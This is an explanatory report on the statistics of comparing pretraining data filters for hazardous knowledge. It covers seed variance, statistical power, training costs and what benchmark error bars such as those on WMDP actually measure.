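# Seed variance and statistical power when comparing pretraining data filters by training models

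## How filters are compared by training models, and the statistics this needs

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across hundreds of billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Models acquire most of their knowledge at this stage. Some of the text covers dangerous subjects, such as how to alter a virus or make a nerve agent. A pretraining data filter is a program that finds and removes such documents before training begins. It might use a list of suspicious terms, a small classifier, or the same classifier with a stricter cut-off. Each version is a *filter variant*, and using no filter at all also counts as a variant.

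To compare two filters, developers train a separate model on the data each one keeps, then test both models. Training involves random choices, so two runs of the same recipe on the same data end with different scores. The limited number of questions in any test adds more noise. A two-point gap may therefore come from the filters or from chance. Separating these explanations statistically requires repeated training, which is expensive.

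### Why sorting documents well is not enough

Researchers can also check a filter without training a new language model, which takes less compute. They run the filter on documents already labeled harmful or harmless and count its mistakes. *Recall* is the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of caught documents that are harmful. The F1 score combines the two into one number, with 1 as a perfect result.

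A classifier's F1 score can also point to the wrong filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes several classifiers that Anthropic built to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model working from written instructions had the best F1 score, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. The large model was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the team used it as a second step after the small one. They then trained models on the filtered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score on hazardous questions, while the two-step filter slightly raised it. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was the labelled documents, which a language model had written and which may not have resembled real pretraining text. Chance could also explain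 the result, since random variation alone can easily produce a small difference between two training runs.

A filter that sorts documents poorly does not necessarily do much damage to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered biology text with a list of 6,178 terms. The list caught 98% of the target documents, but on a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were real targets. The model trained on the remaining text averaged 55.53% on general tests, compared with 56.05% for the model trained without a filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and found that filtering can still work with noisy labels if the pretraining run is large enough.

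A filter's effect also depends on the model trained on its output. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested filters for text quality rather than hazards, but the point applies to both. It compared a pool of about 670 million tokens with five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered pool eventually beat every filtered version, but only with a large enough model and enough training steps. Counting the filters' sorting errors could not have predicted this, because the count does not depend on model size.

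### The experiment step by step

The filter first scores every document. Chen and colleagues' classifier produces one number for harmfulness. O'Brien and colleagues also built a two-stage version, which sends any document with two or more terms from the list to a classifier and keeps the rest.

The developer then chooses a threshold and removes the documents that score above it. This choice makes a large difference. In the last stage of O'Brien and colleagues' training data, a threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of the documents and a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%. One classifier can therefore produce many filters, each with a different balance between safety and usefulness.

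Filtering leaves a smaller corpus, and a model trained on less text tends to be worse at everything. To control for this, developers refill the filtered corpus to its original size. Chen and colleagues drew extra documents from a larger pool. O'Brien and colleagues continued training slightly past one full pass over the filtered text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, applied the design to models trained on protein sequences, filtering out viral proteins and giving every model the same number of steps and the same token budget. Adding new documents is not quite equivalent to repeating old ones, but the difference is probably small when a filter removes only a few percent of the corpus.

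Then the developer trains a model from scratch on each corpus, using the same architecture and settings. Each trained model is given two kinds of test. The *hazard score* measures knowledge that the filter should remove, so lower is better. *Retained-ability scores* measure what the filter should leave intact. Both are necessary, since a filter that deleted all of biology would produce a very good hazard score. The most informative retained-ability tests cover subjects close to what the filter targets. Chen and colleagues used the chemistry and biology questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and added tests of prose, code and mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into 53 topics far from the filtered material and a separate set of high-school and college biology.

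Neither kind of score means much without the unfiltered model's score for comparison. At their chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues lowered the hazard score from 33.7% to 30.8%, a difference of fewer than three questions in a hundred. Guessing on a four-option test yields 25%, the *chance level*, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance. The filter removed 2.9 of those points, which is the "33% relative" reduction in their summary.

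### WMDP, the usual hazard test

Most of these hazard scores come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of four-option questions released by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions avoid truly dangerous information and instead cover its precursors, neighbours and components, on the theory that a model without this surrounding knowledge will also lack the dangerous knowledge.

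The first version of the test had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The version that Li and colleagues published at ICML has 3,668. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that 1,273 of these cover biology and 408 cover chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. Filter studies often use only the part that matches their filter, so a hazard score can be based on far fewer questions than the full test contains.

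Scoring usually relies on the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, rather than on a written answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the standard procedure for the chemistry part. The model receives the question, the four options and the cue "Answer:". The software then reads the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A to D and counts the most likely letter as its choice. This suits models fresh from pretraining, which may not yet follow instructions well.

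Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, and that three language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 without seeing the question. A model may therefore score well above 25% with little hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions and reported results on the other 868, though a shorter test gives a less precise score. They also made a set of 1,076 questions in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives.

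### The statistical terms, with one worked example

A *run* is one complete training of a model on one filter variant's data, so training six variants five times each takes thirty runs.

The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose a developer trains a model on the unfiltered corpus with seed 1 and gets a hazard score of 43%, then changes only the seed and gets 45%. Both scores are valid draws from the range of results that this recipe can produce.

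Suppose the developer goes on to train with five seeds and gets scores of 43, 43, 44, 45 and 45%, with a mean of 44%. The *standard deviation* measures how far single runs typically fall from the mean. It is calculated by squaring each run's distance from the mean (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root. This gives √(4/4), or exactly 1 percentage point. When the runs differ only in their seed, this spread is the *seed variance*.

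The *standard error* measures how much the mean would vary if the whole set of runs were repeated. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With five runs and a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. Halving it would take twenty runs.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range built so that, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true mean. With many runs, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured mean. With only five runs, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the multiplier rises to 2.78. This gives 44 ± 1.2, or 42.8% to 45.2%.

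Published hazard scores often come with a different kind of interval, which reflects *question-sampling error*, the uncertainty from asking one set of questions and not others like them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives one model 78.1 ± 2.3% on the 1,273 biology questions and 64.6 ± 4.5% on the 408 chemistry questions. Those widths are about what the number of questions alone would produce, and they don't measure how much scores would vary between training runs.

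A *false positive* is a conclusion that two filters differ when they do not. Suppose two filters have identical effects, each is tested with one training run, and the standard deviation between runs is 1 point. The gap between their scores then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. A developer who declares a winner whenever the gap exceeds 2 points will get a false positive about 16% of the time. Lowering that rate to the usual 5% requires a threshold of about 2.8 points.

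That caution makes true differences easier to miss. An experiment's *power* is the probability that it detects a true difference of a stated size. Suppose one filter really lowers the hazard score by 2 points more than the other. With one run per filter and the 2.8-point rule, the developer will detect the difference only about 29% of the time. With five runs per filter, power rises to about 88% if the developer already knows the standard deviation, or 79% if the developer has to estimate it from the same ten runs. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

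These figures assume a seed variance of 1 point, chosen for easy arithmetic. They also leave out question-sampling error, which makes filters harder to compare if the results are meant to generalise to other questions.

### The run is the unit, and the run is what costs money

A claim about a filter is a claim about the models that training on its output tends to produce, regardless of seed. A developer who trains one model and tests it on 1,273 questions has 1,273 observations of that model but only one of the filter. Adding questions or retesting the same model would make the estimate of its score more precise, but would not show how much scores vary between training runs. Measuring that variation requires repeating the whole training with different seeds.

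Few teams train each configuration with more than one seed. Maiwald and colleagues trained a single model per combination of size and filter because pretraining is expensive, and they acknowledge that this makes them less confident in the differences between models of different sizes.

The size of the bill follows from a standard rule of thumb. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) for every parameter and every token: two when the model makes its prediction, and four when the training procedure works out how to correct the weights. For a model of 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the size that O'Brien and colleagues trained, this gives

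6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs.

The rule somewhat underestimates the compute needed. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter and token instead of six, mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory, so the actual total was 3.1 × 10²² operations. One run took about 15,632 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or five days on a cluster of 128.

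Maiwald and colleagues assume a price of $4 per H100-hour. A rough market figure for late November 2026 is $2.95, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Design | Runs | H100-hours | Days on 128 H100s | Cost at $2.95 per hour | Cost at $4 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 15,632 | 5 | $46,000 | $63,000 |
| Six filter variants, one seed each | 6 | 93,792 | 31 | $277,000 | $375,000 |
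| Six filter variants, five seeds each | 30 | 468,960 | 153 | $1.38 million | $1.88 million |

O'Brien and colleagues did all the pretraining for their project under a contract worth $476,000. Training five seeds for each of six variants would cost three to four times as much and occupy the same cluster for five months. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is also small by the standards of 2026.

Making another filter takes very little computation compared with training a model. O'Brien and colleagues put the computation for building their most compute-intensive filter and running it over the data at 0.83% of one training run. A team can therefore easily make far more variants than it has the compute to test even once, and testing each extra variant uses compute that could go to extra seeds.

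Training smaller models reduces the computation needed for repeated runs. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which compares rules for selecting training text, reports averages over three seeds for models of 1.34 billion parameters. By the six-operations rule, one such run on 70 billion tokens needs about a fortieth of the computation of the larger example. But a filter's effect can change with scale. Maiwald and colleagues trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On one of their tests, predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filter caused a statistically significant drop in performance only at 650 million parameters and above. A developer who trained many models at 150 million parameters could have measured the filter's effect at that size very precisely and still missed its effect on larger models.

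## How much identical training recipes differ from run to run

The examples above assumed a seed variance of 1 percentage point. Measured values range from about 0.1 points to more than 2, and much of that range comes from the choice of test. A search found no published seed measurements on WMDP, so anyone planning a filter comparison has to use a figure from other benchmarks, and knowing why runs differ helps in choosing one.

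### Three sources of randomness

The seed controls two of the sources of variation between runs, the starting weights and the order of the data. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the software sets them to small random values before the first step. Many training programs use a separate seed for each source, so an experimenter can vary one and hold the other fixed.

Hardware is a third source of variation. Computers round numbers after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU computes parts of a large sum in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time. Much of the arithmetic in pretraining uses 16-bit formats, which round far more coarsely.

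Differences this small matter because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced and adjusts them so that the model predicts the current batch of text a little better. If two runs differ by one rounding error after the first step, they make slightly different adjustments at the second, which pushes them further apart at the third, and so on for many thousands of steps. Many different settings of the weights predict text about equally well, and the two runs end at different ones.

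*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper about a training algorithm, reports eight runs that were repeated with the same seed, data and settings, on models of up to 720 million parameters. The repeats differed from the originals by at most 0.0029, apparently in *loss*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. Since everything else was fixed, hardware arithmetic is the most likely cause of the differences, which give a rough idea of how much variation hardware adds. Developers can remove that variation by making every calculation repeatable to the last bit, but changing the seed still produces plenty of variation.

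### Why the sources do not add up

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured the effects of the starting-weight seed and the data-order seed separately, on hardware that repeated its arithmetic exactly. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 across five runs that varied both seeds, 0.0076 across five that varied only the starting weights, and 0.0072 across five that varied only the data order.

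If the two sources acted independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add. Varying both seeds would then give

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105,

which is well above the measured 0.0082. Either seed alone produced roughly 90% of the full spread.

The way small disturbances grow would explain this. Once two runs have drifted completely apart, a second disturbance cannot separate them much further, just as a well-shuffled pack of cards becomes no more random with another shuffle. The total variance of the final loss has three parts:

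V = V(weights) + V(order) + V(combination).

V(weights) is the variance from some starting weights doing better than others whatever the data order, and V(order) is the variance from some data orders doing better than others whatever the starting weights. The remaining variance depends on the specific combination of weights and order. Fixing the data order removes only V(order), and fixing the starting weights removes only V(weights). Solving for the three parts using the three measured values attributes about 63% of the variance to the combination, 23% to the weights and 14% to the order.

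Those percentages are very rough because five runs give only a loose estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% interval around 0.0082 extends from about 0.005 to 0.024, so these data alone cannot rule out simple addition. The case against it rests on agreement with other experiments. Kim and colleagues cite Summers and Dinneen (2021) and Jordan (2024), who found that a tiny amount of instability was enough to produce most of the variation between runs. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. The two kinds of seed again produced similar standard deviations, each only slightly below the overall figure.

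*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares the training losses of pairs of runs of a 124-million-parameter model. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was 0.011 when only the starting weights differed and 0.016 when only the data order differed. The second figure may overstate the effect of data order on the finished model, because two runs with different orders train on different text at any given step, and some text is easier to predict.

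Giving every filter variant the same starting weights therefore removes only part of the noise, perhaps a quarter of the variance by the estimate above. Keeping the data order the same is not really possible. When a filter drops a document, every later document moves forward, so two variants trained with the same seed soon read different batches.

### The documents that refill the corpus

The choice of documents to refill the corpus is another source of variation in filter experiments, one that ordinary seed studies lack. If Chen and colleagues had drawn different documents from their larger pool, they would have ended up with a slightly different corpus and model.

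Runs that use different seeds on one refilled corpus all share the same draw, so their spread measures variation among models trained on that corpus and misses variation between draws. A claim about the filter covers every corpus that the filter and the refilling procedure could have produced.

The nearest measurement is in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, which drew five random subsets of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three web corpora and trained a 400-million-parameter model on each subset. Models trained on subsets of the same corpus differed little in accuracy.

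A refill normally replaces only a few percent of the text, but if small disturbances grow as described above, it should still produce about as much variation as a new seed. Unlike a new seed, a refill could also shift the results of every model trained on it in the same direction, because one draw may happen to contain more text about the subject of the hazard test. This seems most likely for rare knowledge, where a handful of documents could make a difference, but none of these experiments measured it. A simple precaution is to draw a new refill for every seed, so that the spread between runs includes both sources of variation without extra training.

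### Similar scores, different answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public record of repeated pretraining. It covers the five smallest sizes of Pythia, an openly released family of language models: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The team trained nine new models at each size, 45 in all, which together with the originals gave ten seeds per size. Every run used about 300 billion tokens, and each seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. The team also released about 7,000 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training.

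Overall accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds of the same size. The individual answers were much less so. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two models would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By the end of training, kappa between models trained with different seeds was about 0.5. On a four-option test where each model uses the four letters equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so at a kappa of 0.5, two models from the same recipe would give the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

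Most of these differences cancel in the total score because each model correctly answers some questions that the other misses, so the two finish close together. But many of a filtered model's answers will differ from the unfiltered model's even if the filter had no effect, so a list of hazard questions that only the filtered model gets wrong is weak evidence of what the filter removed.

Kim and colleagues found further evidence that repeated runs learn different things. When they averaged the predictions of several models that differed only in their seeds, the loss fell, which would not have happened if all the models had made the same mistakes. Three such models together had a lower loss than the team estimated for a single model of unlimited size trained on the same data. Averaging the models' weights instead produced a model that performed close to chance on benchmarks, which suggests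 that the runs had reached quite different solutions.

Van der Wal and colleagues classed only two of the fifty runs in *PolyPythias* as outliers, meaning that their accuracy on a test was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were models with 410 million parameters, and both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in loss during training. Statistics computed from the weights began to look unusual long before the scores dropped. But predicting the final result reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping early would have saved little compute.

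A failed run is especially misleading in a filter comparison because it can lower the hazard score. A developer with one run per variant might credit the filter with removing knowledge that the model failed to learn for unrelated reasons. The developer may notice the failure, since retained-ability scores would probably fall too and a loss spike is easy to see in the training log. But occasional failures also mean that scores may not be normally distributed, and a standard deviation from a few successful runs will understate the risk of an unusually low score.

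### Measured spreads on benchmark scores

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the situation of a developer choosing between filters. The team trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. Several recipes differed only in a quality filter or its cut-off, such as keeping the top 10% or the top 20% of documents. To save compute, they stopped the second and third seeds at a quarter of the planned training for every size below 1 billion parameters, so only the largest models have three complete runs.

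In *DataDecide*, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters reached 2 points for some recipes on most of the ten tests. This maximum probably exaggerates the typical spread, because a standard deviation calculated from three runs is very unreliable and the largest of 25 such estimates tends to be too high. If every recipe had a true standard deviation of 1 point, the largest estimate for a given test would still average about 2 points. The *DataDecide* figure is therefore compatible with the 1-point assumption used earlier.

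Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a standard 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Scores varied across seeds by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, by up to 3 on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, and by 1 to 3 on most other tests. Scores on FDA and SWDE, which test extracting facts from a supplied document, varied by 9 and 8 points. When Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and varied only the starting weights, large differences remained, as one would expect from the loss measurements.

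These figures are swings between runs, not standard deviations. If each swing is the gap between the highest and lowest of eight runs, then for a bell-shaped distribution it averages 2.85 standard deviations. A 4-point swing then implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a 9-point swing about 3.2. Allen-Zhu concluded that only differences larger than the swings are meaningful. That rule is sensible for comparing two single runs but too strict for comparing averages over several runs, which vary less.

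An average over many tests also varies less from seed to seed than individual test scores do. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether a short early phase of training on artificial symbol sequences helps a language model. With three seeds, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5% across the general tests, a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The average gain from the extra phase was similarly steady, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the ordinary model's scores spanned 1.6 points, and the apparent effect of the extra phase ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. With one seed, the researchers could have reported either a small harm or a small benefit to grammar. A hazard score, like BLiMP, is a single test and lacks the stability of a broad average.

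When scores vary little between runs, a few seeds can be enough to show which of two corpora is better. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two cleaned versions of web text. Mean scores on Core, a composite benchmark, were 15.4 and 14.2 points, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.36. Every run on the better corpus outscored every run on the other. The paper's main results compare only one run on each corpus. They rank the two corpora in the same order, but the gap is 1.40 points, about 14% larger than the 1.23-point gap between the five-run means.

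### Seed spread at seven billion parameters

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful per-test figures for larger models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, close to the size that O'Brien and colleagues used for their filters. They trained each model on 210 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the starting weights. Changing the data order as well would probably have made the spread in scores slightly larger.

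The finished models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. The standard deviation was 0.87 points on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,165 difficult school science questions, and 2.04 on COPA, which has only 100 questions about cause and effect. Scores tended to vary more on tests with fewer questions, but size was not the only influence. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, has 1,838 questions and a standard deviation of only 0.39.

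The format of the questions also affects scores and how much they vary between runs. Standard MMLU uses the same lettered format as WMDP. After 210 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter models still averaged 25.9% on it, hardly better than guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Madaan and colleagues also scored the same questions in the *cloze* format, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. The average rose to 37.5%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.12 points. A model could therefore score at chance on WMDP because it had too little training, regardless of the filter.

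The table lists these measurements, with accuracy in percentage points and loss in units of loss. An "≈" marks a standard deviation estimated from a reported range.

| Model size | Runs | What varied | Test | Standard deviation | At chance? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | 5 | Weights and order | Loss | 0.0082 | – | Kim and colleagues |
| 300M | 5 | Weights | Loss | 0.0076 | – | Kim and colleagues |
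| 300M | 5 | Order | Loss | 0.0072 | – | Kim and colleagues |
| 400M | 5 per corpus | Seed | Core composite | 0.39 and 0.36 | No | *ReScraper* |
| 1B | 3 per recipe | Weights and order | Most of ten tests | Up to 2 | BoolQ only | Magnusson and colleagues |
| 1.3B | 8 | Seed | LAMBADA | ≈ 1.4 | No | Allen-Zhu |
| 1.3B | 8 | Seed | BoolQ | ≈ 1.1 | Probably | Allen-Zhu |
| 1.3B | 8 | Seed | FDA | ≈ 3.2 | No | Allen-Zhu |
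| 3B | 3 | Seed | Average of general tests | 0.25 | No | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* |
| 3B | 3 | Seed | BLiMP | ≈ 0.9 | No | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* |
| 7B | 10 | Weights | HellaSwag | 0.12 | No | Madaan and colleagues |
| 7B | 10 | Weights | MMLU, cloze format | 0.12 | No | Madaan and colleagues |
| 7B | 10 | Weights | PIQA | 0.39 | No | Madaan and colleagues |
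| 7B | 10 | Weights | SIQA (social reasoning) | 0.51 | No | Madaan and colleagues |
| 7B | 10 | Weights | ARC Challenge | 0.87 | No | Madaan and colleagues |
| 7B | 10 | Weights | HumanEval (programming) | 1.75 | No | Madaan and colleagues |
| 7B | 10 | Weights | COPA | 2.04 | No | Madaan and colleagues |
| 7B | 10 | Weights | MMLU, lettered format | 0.49 | Yes | Madaan and colleagues |
| 7B | 10 | Weights | AGIEval (exam questions) | 0.93 | Nearly | Madaan and colleagues |

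*PolyPythias* is missing because its published variances are standardised and cannot be converted to percentage points. Its models, which have at most 410 million parameters, scored at chance on ARC Challenge and on three tests of reasoning and language understanding (LogiQA, WinoGrande and WSC). The BoolQ entries reflect Magnusson and colleagues' finding that models with up to 1 billion parameters achieved only trivial performance on that test.

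Scores still vary between runs when models perform at chance. The 7-billion-parameter models varied more on lettered MMLU, where they scored at chance, than on the cloze version, where they scored above it. A filter that lowers a hazard score towards chance (25%) may therefore leave the noise between runs about as large as before.

### Seed spread compared with the usual error bar

Madaan and colleagues also compared the spread between seeds with the 95% interval that reflects question-sampling error. They calculated that interval by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing a random set of questions from the test, with repeats allowed, and rescoring the model on each set. For this comparison they averaged the seed standard deviation over 21 checkpoints from each run, so the figures differ slightly from those in the table.

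On every test, the standard deviation between seeds was smaller than the "±" figure in the 95% interval. For ARC Challenge, the two were 0.80 and 2.74 points. Comparing them directly makes seed variance look relatively smaller than it is, because the "±" figure is 1.96 standard errors. It needs to be divided by 1.96 before it is compared with a standard deviation.

After that correction, ARC Challenge still has more question-sampling error (1.40 points) than seed variance (0.80). On lettered MMLU, seed variance is larger, at 0.57 points compared with 0.37 for question-sampling error. Seed variance is also larger on four more of the fourteen tests that Madaan and colleagues list, counting the two MMLU formats separately. All five of these tests have more than 3,600 questions, so seed variance can be the larger source of error on a long test.

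Seed variation can also exceed question-sampling error on shorter tests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and scored the resulting models on 1,000 questions. The variation between runs was roughly twice the question-sampling error. Fine-tuning differs from pretraining, so that ratio should not be used directly to plan a filter study, but it shows that the usual error bar is not a safe upper limit on seed variance.

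### Whether larger models or larger batches vary less

Developers would like to measure seed variance on small models, which are cheaper to train, and apply the result to large ones. The figures above do not show a simple trend with size. Spreads are 1 to 2 points at 1 billion parameters and less than 1 point on most of the larger tests at 7 billion. But the 7-billion-parameter experiment also used more text, different tests and a fixed data order, any of which could account for part of the change. Spreads differ much more between tests at 7 billion parameters, where they range from 0.12 to 2.04 points, than between the two model sizes.

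Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Signal and Noise*. They trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Tests that varied a lot between seeds also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run, and measuring checkpoint variation takes much less compute. Checkpoint variation explained 82% of the differences between tests in weight-seed noise and 86% in data-order noise. The twenty runs took 23,000 GPU-hours, about one and a half times the chip-hours of one of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter runs.

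Heineman and colleagues then measured checkpoint noise in much larger models. On ARC Challenge, it was 2.1% of the score at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.4% at 7, 13 and 32 billion. On HellaSwag, it fell from 0.5% to 0.3% and stayed there. On lettered MMLU, it was 1.0%, 2.3%, 0.6% and 1.2% at the four sizes. On most tests of knowledge and reasoning, the noise fell between the two smallest models, then either changed little or moved both up and down. These are percentages of the score, and larger models score higher, so the noise fell even less in percentage points. If seed noise behaves like checkpoint noise at these sizes, developers can't count on a larger model to eliminate it.

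Longer training may not reduce the spread between seeds much either. Madaan and colleagues plotted this spread during training for three tests, and it stayed fairly constant as the scores rose.

Much less is known about the effect of batch size, the amount of text the model reads before each update to its weights. A small batch is a less representative sample of the corpus, so each update is noisier. Allen-Zhu used batches of 48 sequences, about 197,000 tokens, and reported large swings. Van der Wal and colleagues used batches of about 2.1 million tokens and found accuracy mostly stable. The two experiments also differ in model size, data, training length and tests, so the difference in stability can't be attributed to batch size alone. Larger batches may not help much, because if a tiny disturbance is enough to send two runs to different solutions, making each update less noisy may only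 delay their separation. Training one model at two batch sizes, with several seeds at each, would measure the effect directly.

### A working figure for WMDP

Among the multiple-choice tests measured at 7 billion parameters, ARC Challenge is the closest in length to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.87 points across runs that differed only in their starting weights. If the ratio from Kim and colleagues' loss measurements also applies to these scores, varying the data order as well would raise that to about 0.94. A standard deviation of one point is therefore a reasonable planning figure for the biology questions. Scores on the 408 chemistry questions probably vary more, because differences between runs on individual questions average out less over a smaller set.

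This estimate could still be too low or too high. School science appears all over the web, while the knowledge behind a WMDP question may come from relatively few documents. Whether a model retains facts that rarely appear in its training data could depend more on chance, which would increase the spread between seeds. But the correct answer to some WMDP questions can be guessed from its length, and models from different seeds may all learn that pattern, which would reduce the spread.

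Closing this gap would require no new training, because the public *DataDecide* models include three finished runs at 1 billion parameters for each of 25 recipes. A researcher could test all 75 on WMDP and calculate the spread within each recipe. If the spread is similar across recipes, pooling the 25 results would give a standard deviation accurate to within about 25%, far better than an estimate from one set of three runs. Models of that size tend to score at chance when they have to choose a letter, so the test should use the cloze format. The result would apply most directly to small models scored the same way.

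## What the error bar on a benchmark score covers

Suppose a model trained on filtered data scores 27% on a hazard test and one trained on unfiltered data scores 31%. A developer deciding whether to release the filtered model wants to know if that model really scores lower, while a developer choosing a filter for the next training run wants to know if the filter produces models that score lower. Most published error bars help answer only the first question, because they apply only to the particular models tested.

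The usual error bar covers only question-sampling error. When each answer is either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(p(1 − p)/Q),

where p is the share of correct answers and Q is the number of questions. Miller adds a term for models that answer the same question differently each time, but has no term for training, because the method compares finished models.

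Other error bars cover variation between repeated runs but not the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises such error bars, including those from the seed measurements by Madaan and colleagues. Madaan and colleagues argue that seed variance is closer to what a developer needs when comparing two data mixtures. Variation between runs is enough for a claim about the exact questions in the benchmark. But WMDP is only a sample of what could be asked about dangerous subjects, so a claim about hazardous knowledge in general needs an error bar that covers both variation between runs and the choice of questions.

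The word "seed" can also mislead. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images, reports a seed variance below 0.5 points. Those seeds control how one finished model generates its answers, so the figure doesn't include training variation. A checklist for conference authors, reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), includes items for stating which sources of variation an error bar captures and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

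### The parts of a score

Take one question answered by one run, with a result of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Statisticians write the result as a sum:

result = overall level + question difficulty + run effect + run-by-question interaction + decoding noise.

The developer wants to know the overall level, which is the average over every possible run and question. Question difficulty makes some questions easier for all runs. The run effect makes one run better or worse on all questions, as a loss spike might. The run-by-question interaction covers cases where one run correctly answers a question that another run missed, though neither is better overall. Decoding noise is the variation in a finished model's answers to the same question.

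The standard WMDP procedure has no decoding noise because it uses the model's probabilities instead of a written answer. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the decoding noise that occurs in tests with written answers, using a programming benchmark. Differences between questions made up 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, so asking each question many times could remove at most 41% of the variance for one model and 5% for another.

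Comparing two filters adds another source of variance, the filter-by-question interaction, because a filter may affect some questions much more than others. For example, it might remove most of what a model knows about viruses but little of what it knows about bacteria.

Now suppose a developer trains R runs on each filter's output, tests them all on Q questions and collects K answers to each question from each run. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n. Each filter's average contains R run effects, so they contribute V(run)/R. It contains R × Q run-by-question interactions, which contribute V(run × question)/(RQ). Subtracting one filter's average from the other's doubles these variances, since both averages are uncertain. If all the models answer the same questions, question difficulty adds the same amount to both averages and cancels. What remains is

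Var(difference) = 2 × [V(filter × question)/Q + V(run)/R + V(run × question)/(RQ) + V(decoding)/(RQK)].

If the two sets of models answer different questions, the developer has to add 2 × V(difficulty)/Q.

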